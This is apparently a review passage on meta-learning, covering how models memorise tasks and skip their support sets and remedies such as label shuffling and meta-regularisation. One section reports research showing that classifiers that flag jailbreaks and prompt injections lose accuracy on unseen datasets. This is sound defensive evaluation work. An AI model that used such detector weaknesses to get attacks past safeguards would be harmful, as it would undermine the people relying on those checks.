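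For an in-distribution test, Setlur, Li and Smith simulated an online shoe shop. Each task is a shopper who likes shoes with two attributes out of 36, and the model has to sort photographs of shoes by whether the shopper likes them. They compared four methods on new shoppers and on the usual new classes of Mini-ImageNet, with five labelled photographs per class. Two of the methods, labelled ridge and SVM in the table, fit a linear classifier to the support set, using features from a shared network.

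| Method | New shoppers, 1,000 training tasks | New shoppers, 50 training tasks | New Mini-ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 86.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge | 85.6% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 85.1% | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | 80.1% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

The top three methods with new shoppers ranked in reverse order with new classes, where Prototypical Networks dropped from first to third. So a good result on one type of test is a poor predictor of results on the other.

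An in-distribution test may also contain very few new tasks. With 1,000 training shoppers, all but 16 of the attribute pairs in the test had occurred in training, so a recogniser that had stored those pairs could have scored well. With 50 training shoppers, most test pairs were probably new, and every method lost about 9 to 11 points. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar pairs, but a model also learns less about shoes in general from 50 tasks.

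Held-out tasks also help researchers decide when to stop training, as in the Omniglot early-stopping experiments. This works only if the validation tasks resemble the test tasks. In one Mini-ImageNet run, Setlur and colleagues compared versions of a model saved after the 30th pass through the data. Their rankings by validation accuracy and by test accuracy had a slight negative correlation (−0.12). On another benchmark, choosing the version with the best validation score lowered test accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the method.

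A large number of test tasks can give false confidence if they all reuse the same few classes. Setlur and colleagues compared two trained models whose accuracy on a pool of 120 unused classes differed by half a percentage point. They tested both on 100 random sets of 20 classes, with 20,000 test tasks per set, and the worse model scored higher in 15% of the comparisons. On a larger benchmark with 160 test classes, the worse model never scored higher.

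### Number and similarity of training tasks

Linear regression allows a more exact test, because the distance between tasks is easy to measure. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used tasks of the form y = w·x, where w is a ten-dimensional vector of length 1. Each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and the angle between two points measures how different the tasks are.

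The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere, meaning all points within a certain angle of a fixed pole. A 15° cap contains only similar tasks, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues tested the transformers on new tasks inside the cap and around the opposite pole. When every training sequence used a fresh task, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only inside their cap. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. Changing the network's depth did not change this threshold, but adding noise to the answers raised it to about 135°.

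They then limited the number of training tasks as well, training four models for each combination of 12 cap sizes and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048 (480 models in total). They counted a test error below 1% of the largest possible error as good, and found three outcomes.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | Poor | Poor |
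| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

Goddard and colleagues call the first outcome in-weights learning. The inputs x were random and contained no information about the task, so these models could not have fitted the training tasks from the query alone. They must have used the support set to identify which stored task applied, which makes them recognisers.

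A model with the second outcome would pass an in-distribution test, and only tasks outside the cap would show its limits. It can still be the better choice for tasks inside the cap. With few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, because they had learned which tasks were likely.

A perfect predictor for the training tasks would fail outside the cap, because it would never consider a task from there. For a 120° cap and a test task 175° from the pole, the nearest task it would consider is 55° away. Its expected squared error would be at least

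2 − 2 cos 55° ≈ 0.85,

however many examples it received. The models trained on wide caps did far better than this, so they had not learned the ideal solution to their training problem.

The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere. The general models had therefore trained on a sample from nearly the whole range of tasks. But coverage alone does not explain the threshold, which was still near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues also cite a study in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to those they had trained on.

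### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A similar test is useful for safety tools that are not meta-learners. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined classifiers that flag malicious prompts to a language model. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that the model has to process). Developers usually train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on other prompts from the same datasets.

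Fomin's mixture had 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After two similar datasets were merged, six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For these 11, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. For example, a classifier can learn that anything resembling an email from the Enron collection is harmless without learning anything about attacks. Dataset identity here corresponds to task identity in meta-learning, although there is no support set to ignore.

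The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested it in the usual way and then with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The overall score was the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. It fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which means the classifier put 88 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order instead of 4.

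Six datasets came with their own test prompts, which allows a comparison of accuracy.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

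The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little. The large drops on Jayavibhav and Qualifire show that the problem also occurs in datasets with more than one label.

The overall score also fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points out of 100 for classifiers built on three other language models. Results for a particular dataset were hard to predict. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks, while one based on a small Qwen model caught none.

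Part of the drop may come from gaps in the training data rather than from a shortcut. If the left-out dataset contains a kind of attack that the other datasets barely cover, even a classifier that had learned only real signs of attack would do worse. Fomin's results suggest that coverage matters. Accuracy on the two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 44.6% when both were missing from training and 71.1% when only the tested one was missing.

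### Features that depend on one dataset

To see what the classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a network's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A second classifier, trained on these features, gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrained it without each dataset i in turn and calculated the feature's retention,

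rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ),

where wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data but only 0.1 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.05. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts. Eight of them were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so they probably helped mainly by identifying a dataset. The other six were much more common in malicious prompts and would have looked like real signs of attack in a simpler check. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out. The count depends on the cut-off, with shortcuts making up 14% of the top features at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

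Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be relevant to attacks. For instance, a feature that detects password requests could lose most of its weight without Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract passwords.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 5.6% by chance, so this information is easy to find in the activations. But removing all 14 shortcut features only lowered the malicious-prompt classifier's average score on left-out datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features made up for the missing ones and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

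Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted the dataset. This had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. The effect of removing the dataset-predicting directions varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, which makes it hard to remove one without the other. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, including this one, raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

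### Attention patterns

The Markov-chain transformers of Gibson and colleagues are small enough to examine in more detail. Here, the recogniser is a network that identifies which stored chain produced a sequence, and the learner is a network that estimates the transition probabilities afresh.

Attention weights show how much a layer draws on each earlier position. Gibson and colleagues measured how much the first layer attended to the previous state, and how much the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also measured how widely each layer spread its attention, using

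n = e^H, with H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of attention on position i. If a layer attends equally to all 256 positions in a sequence, n is 256. With ten states, the current one makes up about a tenth of the sequence, so a layer that attends equally to whatever followed it has an n of about 25.

| Measurement | Recogniser | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, attention to the previous state | High | High |
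| Second layer, attention to what followed the current state before | Low | High |
| Second layer, spread of attention | Wide | Narrow |

The table shows the recogniser that identifies chains from their transitions. A recogniser that uses only the frequency of each state also spreads its attention widely in the first layer.

The recogniser and the learner differ here only in the second layer, and even that difference depends on how the learner works. Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out the learner's usual method, but the network could still learn to predict new chains if its internal vectors were long enough. Widely spread attention therefore does not prove recognition.

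### Tracing the circuit

An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information a layer gathers. To test this, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph of 23 connections between its parts and recorded the signal along each one for 512 sequences. They then replaced one signal at a time with its average over those sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with a large effect formed a draft circuit. To check it, they disabled all the other connections at once, then tried adding and removing individual ones. With minor changes, the circuits alone kept much of the full network's performance.

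Whereas the learner's circuit looks up what followed the current state before, the recogniser's turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and averages these into a single task vector,

v = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

The last part of the network predicts the next state from v and the current state. This tracing shows which connections matter, but not what v contains. Either v could identify a stored chain, or it could hold the transition probabilities observed in the sequence. In the second case, the network would be using the same circuit to learn the chain from the sequence.

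### What a task vector contains

Gibson and colleagues plotted the recogniser's task vectors and found that they clustered by chain, with the clusters growing more separate as training went on. The information in the vectors about which chain was in use also rose towards its maximum of log₂ K bits for K chains, or 6 bits for 64 chains.

These findings fit a recogniser, but a learner could produce them too. In the coin example, the learner's estimates for the training coins cluster tightly around 0.2 and 0.8 after 100 flips. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal state, could identify the kind of coin from the estimate, even though the learner has not stored either kind. Any model that adapts well to a task must represent something about it, so its internal states will usually differ between tasks, as METTA's did.

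A fairer comparison asks which kind of information the vectors hold best. Gibson and colleagues trained one decoder to name the chain and another to recover the observed transition frequencies. For each decoder, they calculated

(L − L_own) / (L_other − L_own),

where L is the decoder's loss on the network's task vectors. L_own is its loss on vectors optimised for the same purpose, and L_other its loss on vectors optimised for the other decoder's purpose. A value below 1 means that the vectors hold more of this information than they would as a by-product. The value was below 1 for the chain's identity, provided there were not too many chains for the size of the vectors, but always above 1 for the transition frequencies. This points to recognition. For a learner that stores the transition frequencies in its task vector, we would expect the second value to be below 1.

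A decoder shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the answers change. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted the next state by applying B's transition probabilities to the current state in A's sequence. The vector therefore determined which set of probabilities the network applied.

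Even this experiment would give the same result for a recogniser and for a learner that stored B's observed transitions in the vector. A stricter version would insert a vector from a chain absent from training. A learner's predictions should then follow the new chain, while a recogniser's should follow one or more of the chains it stored during training.

An intervention that changes the answers is easier to interpret than one that doesn't. Fomin removed 14 features with almost no effect, but this may only mean that the same information was available elsewhere.

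### Weights attached to the identity code

In the sine-wave experiment, task identity enters the network through a 20-number code. The code feeds into a layer of 100 units, so 2,000 weights connect it to the rest of the network. Yin and colleagues compared these weights in ordinary models and in models trained with their penalty on information in the weights. With the penalty, these 2,000 weights were close to zero.

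If the weights through which the code enters the network are all exactly zero, the code cannot affect the answer. Large weights suggest that it does, but less conclusively, because later layers could cancel their effect. Yin and colleagues tested this more directly by holding the code fixed and changing the labelled examples. The ordinary conditional neural process kept giving the height that the code indicated.

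This inspection is possible only because the experimenters supplied task identity as a separate input. In the pose experiment, the network recognises each object from the whole picture, so there is no small group of weights to check. Weights of zero also don't prove that a model is a learner. A model that cannot use the task-identity input could still have stored the 20 training amplitudes and use the support set to choose among them. Yin and colleagues drew the test amplitudes from the whole range between 0.1 and 4, so a model restricted to the 20 stored values would be off by up to 0.1 in amplitude on most test waves. This error is no larger than the noise they added to each point, so such a recogniser would be hard to tell from a learner by test error alone.

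## Making the shortcut useless in training

Preventing the shortcut also tests whether it caused the failure. If a meta-learner fails because task identity lets it answer without the support set, it should begin to adapt once task identity stops helping. Experimenters have mainly tried to prevent the shortcut by changing the training tasks so that a stored answer is often wrong, or by leaving the tasks alone and penalising the model for storing answers.

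### Label shuffling as encryption

Rajendran and colleagues describe the random numbering of classes as a form of encryption. For each training task, a random key, ε, changes the labels in both the support set and the queries. The query photograph does not contain the key, and storing the key in the weights doesn't help because the next task has a new one. The model can recover the key only by comparing the support photographs with their changed labels.

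The support set and the queries must use the same key. With separate keys, the labelled examples would give no information about the right answers to the queries, and no model could do better than chance.

Changing a photograph's label while keeping the image turns one task into several, whereas ordinary data augmentation only adds examples to the same task. Ordinary augmentation therefore does not prevent memorisation. If a photograph of a dog is rotated and keeps its label, a network can learn that a rotated dog is still class 3.

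Rajendran and colleagues prove how much uncertainty the key adds. If X is the input, Y the original answer and Y′ the changed one, then

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε).

With fixed labels, the input determines the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero. After the change, the query alone leaves H(ε) bits of the answer undetermined, and the model has to get them from the support set.

The theorem holds if the mapping from (ε, x, y) to (x, y′) is one-to-one, so that an input and its changed label together reveal the key. Each pair (x, y′) then comes from exactly one triple, and the key is independent of the data, so p(x, y′) = p(ε) p(x, y). Taking logarithms and averaging gives H(X, Y′) = H(ε) + H(X, Y), and subtracting H(X) from both sides gives the result.

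Suppose a task has five classes and the key shifts every class number by the same 0 to 4 places, wrapping round from 5 to 1. A dog that was always class 3 is now equally likely to have any of the five numbers, so the uncertainty about its number rises from 0 to log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. One labelled example is enough to work out the shift.

Shuffling the five numbers violates the one-to-one condition. There are 120 possible orders, so the key contains log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits, but the label of one photograph has only five possible values, so its uncertainty is at most about 2.3 bits. For example, knowing that the dog is now class 4 still leaves 24 possible orders. Rajendran and colleagues cover this case separately, arguing that a random order makes every label equally likely and so raises the uncertainty to its maximum. A model that has to answer queries about all five classes needs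 to know the whole order, and therefore needs the full 6.9 bits.

Experimenters can run a more gradual version of the test in the simplified state space model of Tong and colleagues by varying how often the permanent labels are wrong. In the earlier example with 100 items and a twentieth of the signal surviving, memorisation started four times as fast as reading the sequence when 5% of labels were flipped. By the same formula, the two start equally fast at about 39%, and reading starts more than twice as fast at 45%. As the rate approaches 50%, the permanent labels become useless and the initial pull towards memorising them vanishes. The formula describes only the start of training in a very simple model, but its results are consistent with the diagnosis.

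### Accuracy with shuffled labels

After comparing fixed labels, shuffled numbers within fixed groups, and fully mixed tasks on Mini-ImageNet, Rajendran and colleagues extended the comparison to other methods and data. They collected a dataset, D'Claw, in which the model must judge from a photograph whether an object in a robot's claw is the right way round.

| Method and dataset | Fixed labels | Shuffled order | Fully mixed tasks |
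|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, Mini-ImageNet | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Prototypical Networks, Mini-ImageNet | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Matching Networks, Mini-ImageNet | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| MAML, D'Claw | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

Shuffling the order raised MAML's accuracy but did not change the accuracy of Prototypical Networks or Matching Networks, which cannot ignore the support set. Shuffling therefore helped only the method that could take the shortcut, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

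Task recognition remains possible, since a model could memorize every shuffled version of a task. The 64 training classes form at most 12 separate groups of five, each with 120 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 tasks. Drawing the classes freely gives about 915 million. The larger number of tasks may explain some of MAML's further gain of 3.3 points with fully mixed tasks, although mixing also trains the model on more kinds of comparison.

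### Random offsets for numerical answers

In regression, the experimenter can add the same random offset to all of a task's answers. In the pose experiment, this amounts to moving the object's reference orientation. Using n equally likely offsets adds log₂(n) bits, so four offsets add 2 bits. A network that has stored one reference orientation for each object has to use the labelled views to find out which of the four offsets applies.

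Offsets reduced MAML's error in the pose results, but too much randomness can make the intended solution too hard to learn. When Rajendran and colleagues drew the offset from a continuous range, the gap between training and test error shrank, but the network no longer fitted even the training tasks well. MAML did best with two possible offsets and a regularised version with four, and both got worse as the number grew further. The researchers suspect that too much noise in the labels made the gradients too noisy for the network and settings they used.

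### Penalising stored information

Yin and colleagues developed meta-regularisation for tasks whose labels cannot be changed. They limit the information that reaches the answer from the query and the weights, so a model that still has to answer correctly must make more use of the support set. They use this method because the ideal objective, maximising I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ), is impractical. Calculating that quantity, which is zero in complete memorisation, requires an average over all possible support sets.

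The first version limits what passes through the network's activations. The network turns the query into a noisy intermediate vector, z*, and predicts the answer from z* and the support set. Training minimises

loss + β · KL( q(z* | x*, θ) ‖ r(z*) ),

where q is the distribution of z* for this query, r is a fixed standard normal distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first lies from the second. If the two are identical for every query, z* contains no information about the query. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

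A network can get around this penalty by working out the memorised answer first and passing only the answer through z*. An orientation accurate to one part in a hundred takes less than 7 bits, while the picture it comes from takes about 131,000 (128 × 128 pixels at one byte each). A penalty strict enough to block the answer would block almost everything else too. Yin and colleagues suggest that this workaround is why the activation penalty sometimes failed in the pose experiment, depending on the learning rate.

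The second version penalises information in the weights. Each penalised weight becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network draws the weight from it at random. The objective has the same form,

loss + β · KL( q(θ) ‖ r(θ) ),

and for a single weight the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A weight with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. A weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Storing the reference orientations of 50 objects takes many precise weights, so the penalty is large. The model can no longer avoid the penalty by sending only the answer through a narrow channel, because the weights that compute the answer are penalized too. Yin and colleagues don't penalize the weights that adapt to the task, so the model can still process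 the support set in complicated ways.

| Experiment | Measure | No penalty | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poses, MAML | Squared error | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Poses, conditional neural process | Squared error | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way, one drawing each, MAML | Accuracy | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way, five drawings each, MAML | Accuracy | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way, one photograph each, MAML | Accuracy | 26.3% | 43.6% |
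| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way, five photographs each, MAML | Accuracy | 41.6% | 53.8% |

In the classification experiments, the penalty also kept MAML's pre-update accuracy on the training tasks near chance, so the improvement came with greater use of the support set. The labels stayed fixed throughout. Because the penalty, unlike shuffling, does not change the tasks, this result separately confirms the diagnosis.

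Despite its gains on Mini-ImageNet, the penalised model scored less than three points higher than a method with no meta-learning. That method, which gives each query the label of the most similar example, scored 41.1% and 51.0%. Preventing memorisation does not by itself teach a model to distinguish unfamiliar classes.

The pose result is also in some doubt. Rajendran and colleagues could not reproduce the error of 2.26, even with the published code and settings its authors suggested, and thought another setting might be responsible. Their best model for this task combined random offsets with randomly drawn weights but set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the noise in the weights rather than the limit on information.

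When MAML memorises, its weights hardly change during adaptation, so they end up almost the same for every task. Pan and colleagues address this more directly by rewarding the model for ending up with different weights for different tasks, in proportion to how different the tasks are. On Omniglot with fixed labels, they report accuracy gains of about 36% for MAML and for a network with memory. However, the weights could move apart in ways that have nothing to do with solving the tasks.

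### Misleading features in the support set

A model that uses its support set can still learn the wrong feature from it. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) studied both problems with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background usually but not always matches the type of bird.

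They first trained a transformer on sequences of labelled photographs from this single task. The model did not use the examples. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, it was about as accurate with 512 examples as with two.

To make the transformer use the examples, Harutyunyan and colleagues scrambled the inputs and left the labels unchanged. A separate network had already turned each photograph into a list of 768 numbers. For each training sequence, they picked a new random order for these numbers and applied it to every photograph in the sequence. The order acts as a shared key, like the shuffled class numbers, and the transformer began to learn from its examples. An earlier attempt with 10,000 stored rotations of the inputs had been less effective because the transformer could still partly memorise them.

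Scrambling the inputs reduced the transformer's reliance on the background but did not eliminate it, so Harutyunyan and colleagues also changed the queries. In the support set, 90% of the birds still had their usual background, but among the training queries bird and background were unrelated. A model that learned "water means waterbird" from the examples was therefore wrong on half the queries. They also made a harder version of the dataset by adding a strong background signal to the 768 numbers. After training on this version with scrambled inputs and changed queries, the transformer beat three standard methods, including one designed to improve performance on the groups where a classifier does worst, at every number of examples.

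However, the transformer had learned to ignore one particular background signal. A model trained on the original photographs and tested on the harder version got every bird with the usual background right and every bird with the unusual one wrong.

Training on many tasks with different misleading features helped somewhat. Harutyunyan and colleagues built such tasks from pairs of animal categories, for example by replacing some of the numbers for a few cats with those of dogs. The model handled new animals and the original bird photographs but failed completely on the harder version. It worked until the added background signal reached about 40% of the average length of a photograph's vector. The method also requires a record of the misleading feature for every training example, which takes a lot of work to produce for real photographs but is automatically available for synthetic ones.

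Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, argue that misleading features can also come from other training tasks. If colour matters in one task and shape in another, training on both may create a false link between colour and the labels of the shape task. They call this a task confounder. To measure how task i affects task j, they use the ratio

R = (loss on j after adapting to i and then j) / (loss on j after adapting to j only).

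A ratio above 1 means that adapting to task i did harm. The ratio was calculated for MAML with 300 training and 100 test tasks from Mini-ImageNet. The effects became more favourable as training went on, but some harmful pairs always remained.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, MetaCRL, learns a set of separate features and selects a small subset for each task. They report significant improvements on several benchmarks. But the ratio alone is weak evidence for their explanation. If classes are numbered randomly in each task, adapting to one task can tie an output to a class that has a different number in the next, which would raise the ratio even without a misleading feature.

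### Language-model training that requires the context

Language models can often answer from the usual meaning of the labels, as the tests with random and flipped labels showed. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, applied label shuffling to this problem. They further trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and labels such as "positive" replaced by arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000. They tested the models on 11 other datasets, with symbols that had not appeared in this training.

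| Model | Ordinary labels and instructions, before | After | Arbitrary labels, no instructions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9% | 57.6% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 50.5% | 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 58.1% | 63.6% |

Random guessing scores 42.4%, so the smallest model had learned almost nothing from examples with arbitrary labels before the extra training. The training also made all three models 26 to 34 points better at following flipped labels, even though it included none. On average, though, they were still not significantly better than chance.

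More recently, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, had a language model rewrite real passages into short exercises. Each exercise defines a label, term or rule in the prompt, then asks a question that can be answered only by using that definition. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on these exercises and compared it with a copy trained on the original passages. With made-up labels, training on the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three text-classification datasets that were not used in them.

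Another experiment by Yang and colleagues tested whether blocking a shortcut is enough. Each prompt defined made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations and asked for the fourth. A model could correctly combine two definitions, or it could wrongly copy an ending from the most similar example. The researchers penalised a smaller model's attention to the ending it tended to copy. That attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

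When synthetic documents with questions of this kind replaced 3% of the training text, the 1.7-billion-parameter model soon stopped preferring the copied answer and eventually wrote the correct form almost every time. Another billion tokens of ordinary text containing definitions did not have this effect. The contrast with meta-regularisation probably comes from the training data. In a meta-learner's tasks, using the support set helps on every query once the shortcut is removed, whereas combining two new definitions rarely helps to predict ordinary text.

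The benefits were narrow. The exercises did not improve performance on the word endings, and scores fell by a few points on a set of reasoning problems that also rely on facts in the prompt. Training on word endings did not reliably improve other tasks that require combining rules.

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on computer-generated questions about invented people and places, so the models could not answer from memorized facts about the real world. They improved on real questions that require combining several facts, although the training had taught them no real facts.

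### What is lost when stored answers stop working

Yin and colleagues point out that a prescription system cannot train on random prescriptions, because symptoms help predict which drug will work. Swapping the names of two drugs throughout a patient's record would force the system to use the history, but it would also remove this relation between symptoms and drugs. Suppose that 90% of patients with certain symptoms respond to drug A. For a patient with no history, a system trained on the real names could be right 90% of the time, while one trained on swapped names would be right only half the time.

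Wei and colleagues found a similar loss. Their smallest model got better with arbitrary labels but lost more than six points with ordinary labels, whose meanings are useful. The larger models did not have this problem.

Meta-regularisation lets designers control how much information a model stores in its weights, but they have to find the right penalty strength. In the pose experiment, a weak penalty did not prevent memorisation, and a very strong one left too little information in the weights for the model to do the task.

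Training can also make a model too dependent on its context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained language models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, each preceded by eight documents. In separate runs, none, four or all of the documents came from the same field as the question. The more relevant the training documents were, the better the models did when later given documents supporting the right answer. But the models also did worse without documents and were more easily misled by documents supporting a wrong answer.

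Uzunoglu and colleagues call this context addiction. They explain it as the reverse of memorisation, because when the context supplies the information, there is less pressure during training to store it in the weights. A prescription system with this problem would do badly for patients with no history, and would follow a history even if it contained errors.

### Which new tasks help

Shuffling labels, scrambling inputs and inventing worlds all increase the number of training tasks, but the new tasks also have to differ in a way that matters at test time. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared sampling every training task equally often with sampling equally from each group of similar tasks, which gave the model a more varied mix. The more varied mix lowered performance on one set of test tasks and raised it on another. In both cases, the sampling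 scheme that favoured tasks similar to the test tasks did better.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of entirely synthetic data. Each training sequence came from a new small random program, which they call a language, so there were as many tasks as sequences. Memorising individual languages was therefore useless, and the model could predict a sequence only by working out its rules from the part it had already seen.

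With its weights fixed, the model then processed Wikipedia text in six real languages. Its prediction loss started at 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. It also compressed source code, protein sequences and recorded sound better than standard compression programs. But the model starts with no knowledge of any real language and needs a very long text to make up for it.

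The choice of tasks still mattered. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their random programs some slowly changing parts so that distant symbols would be related, as in real text. They also chose the program generator's settings by how well the trained model predicted natural language.
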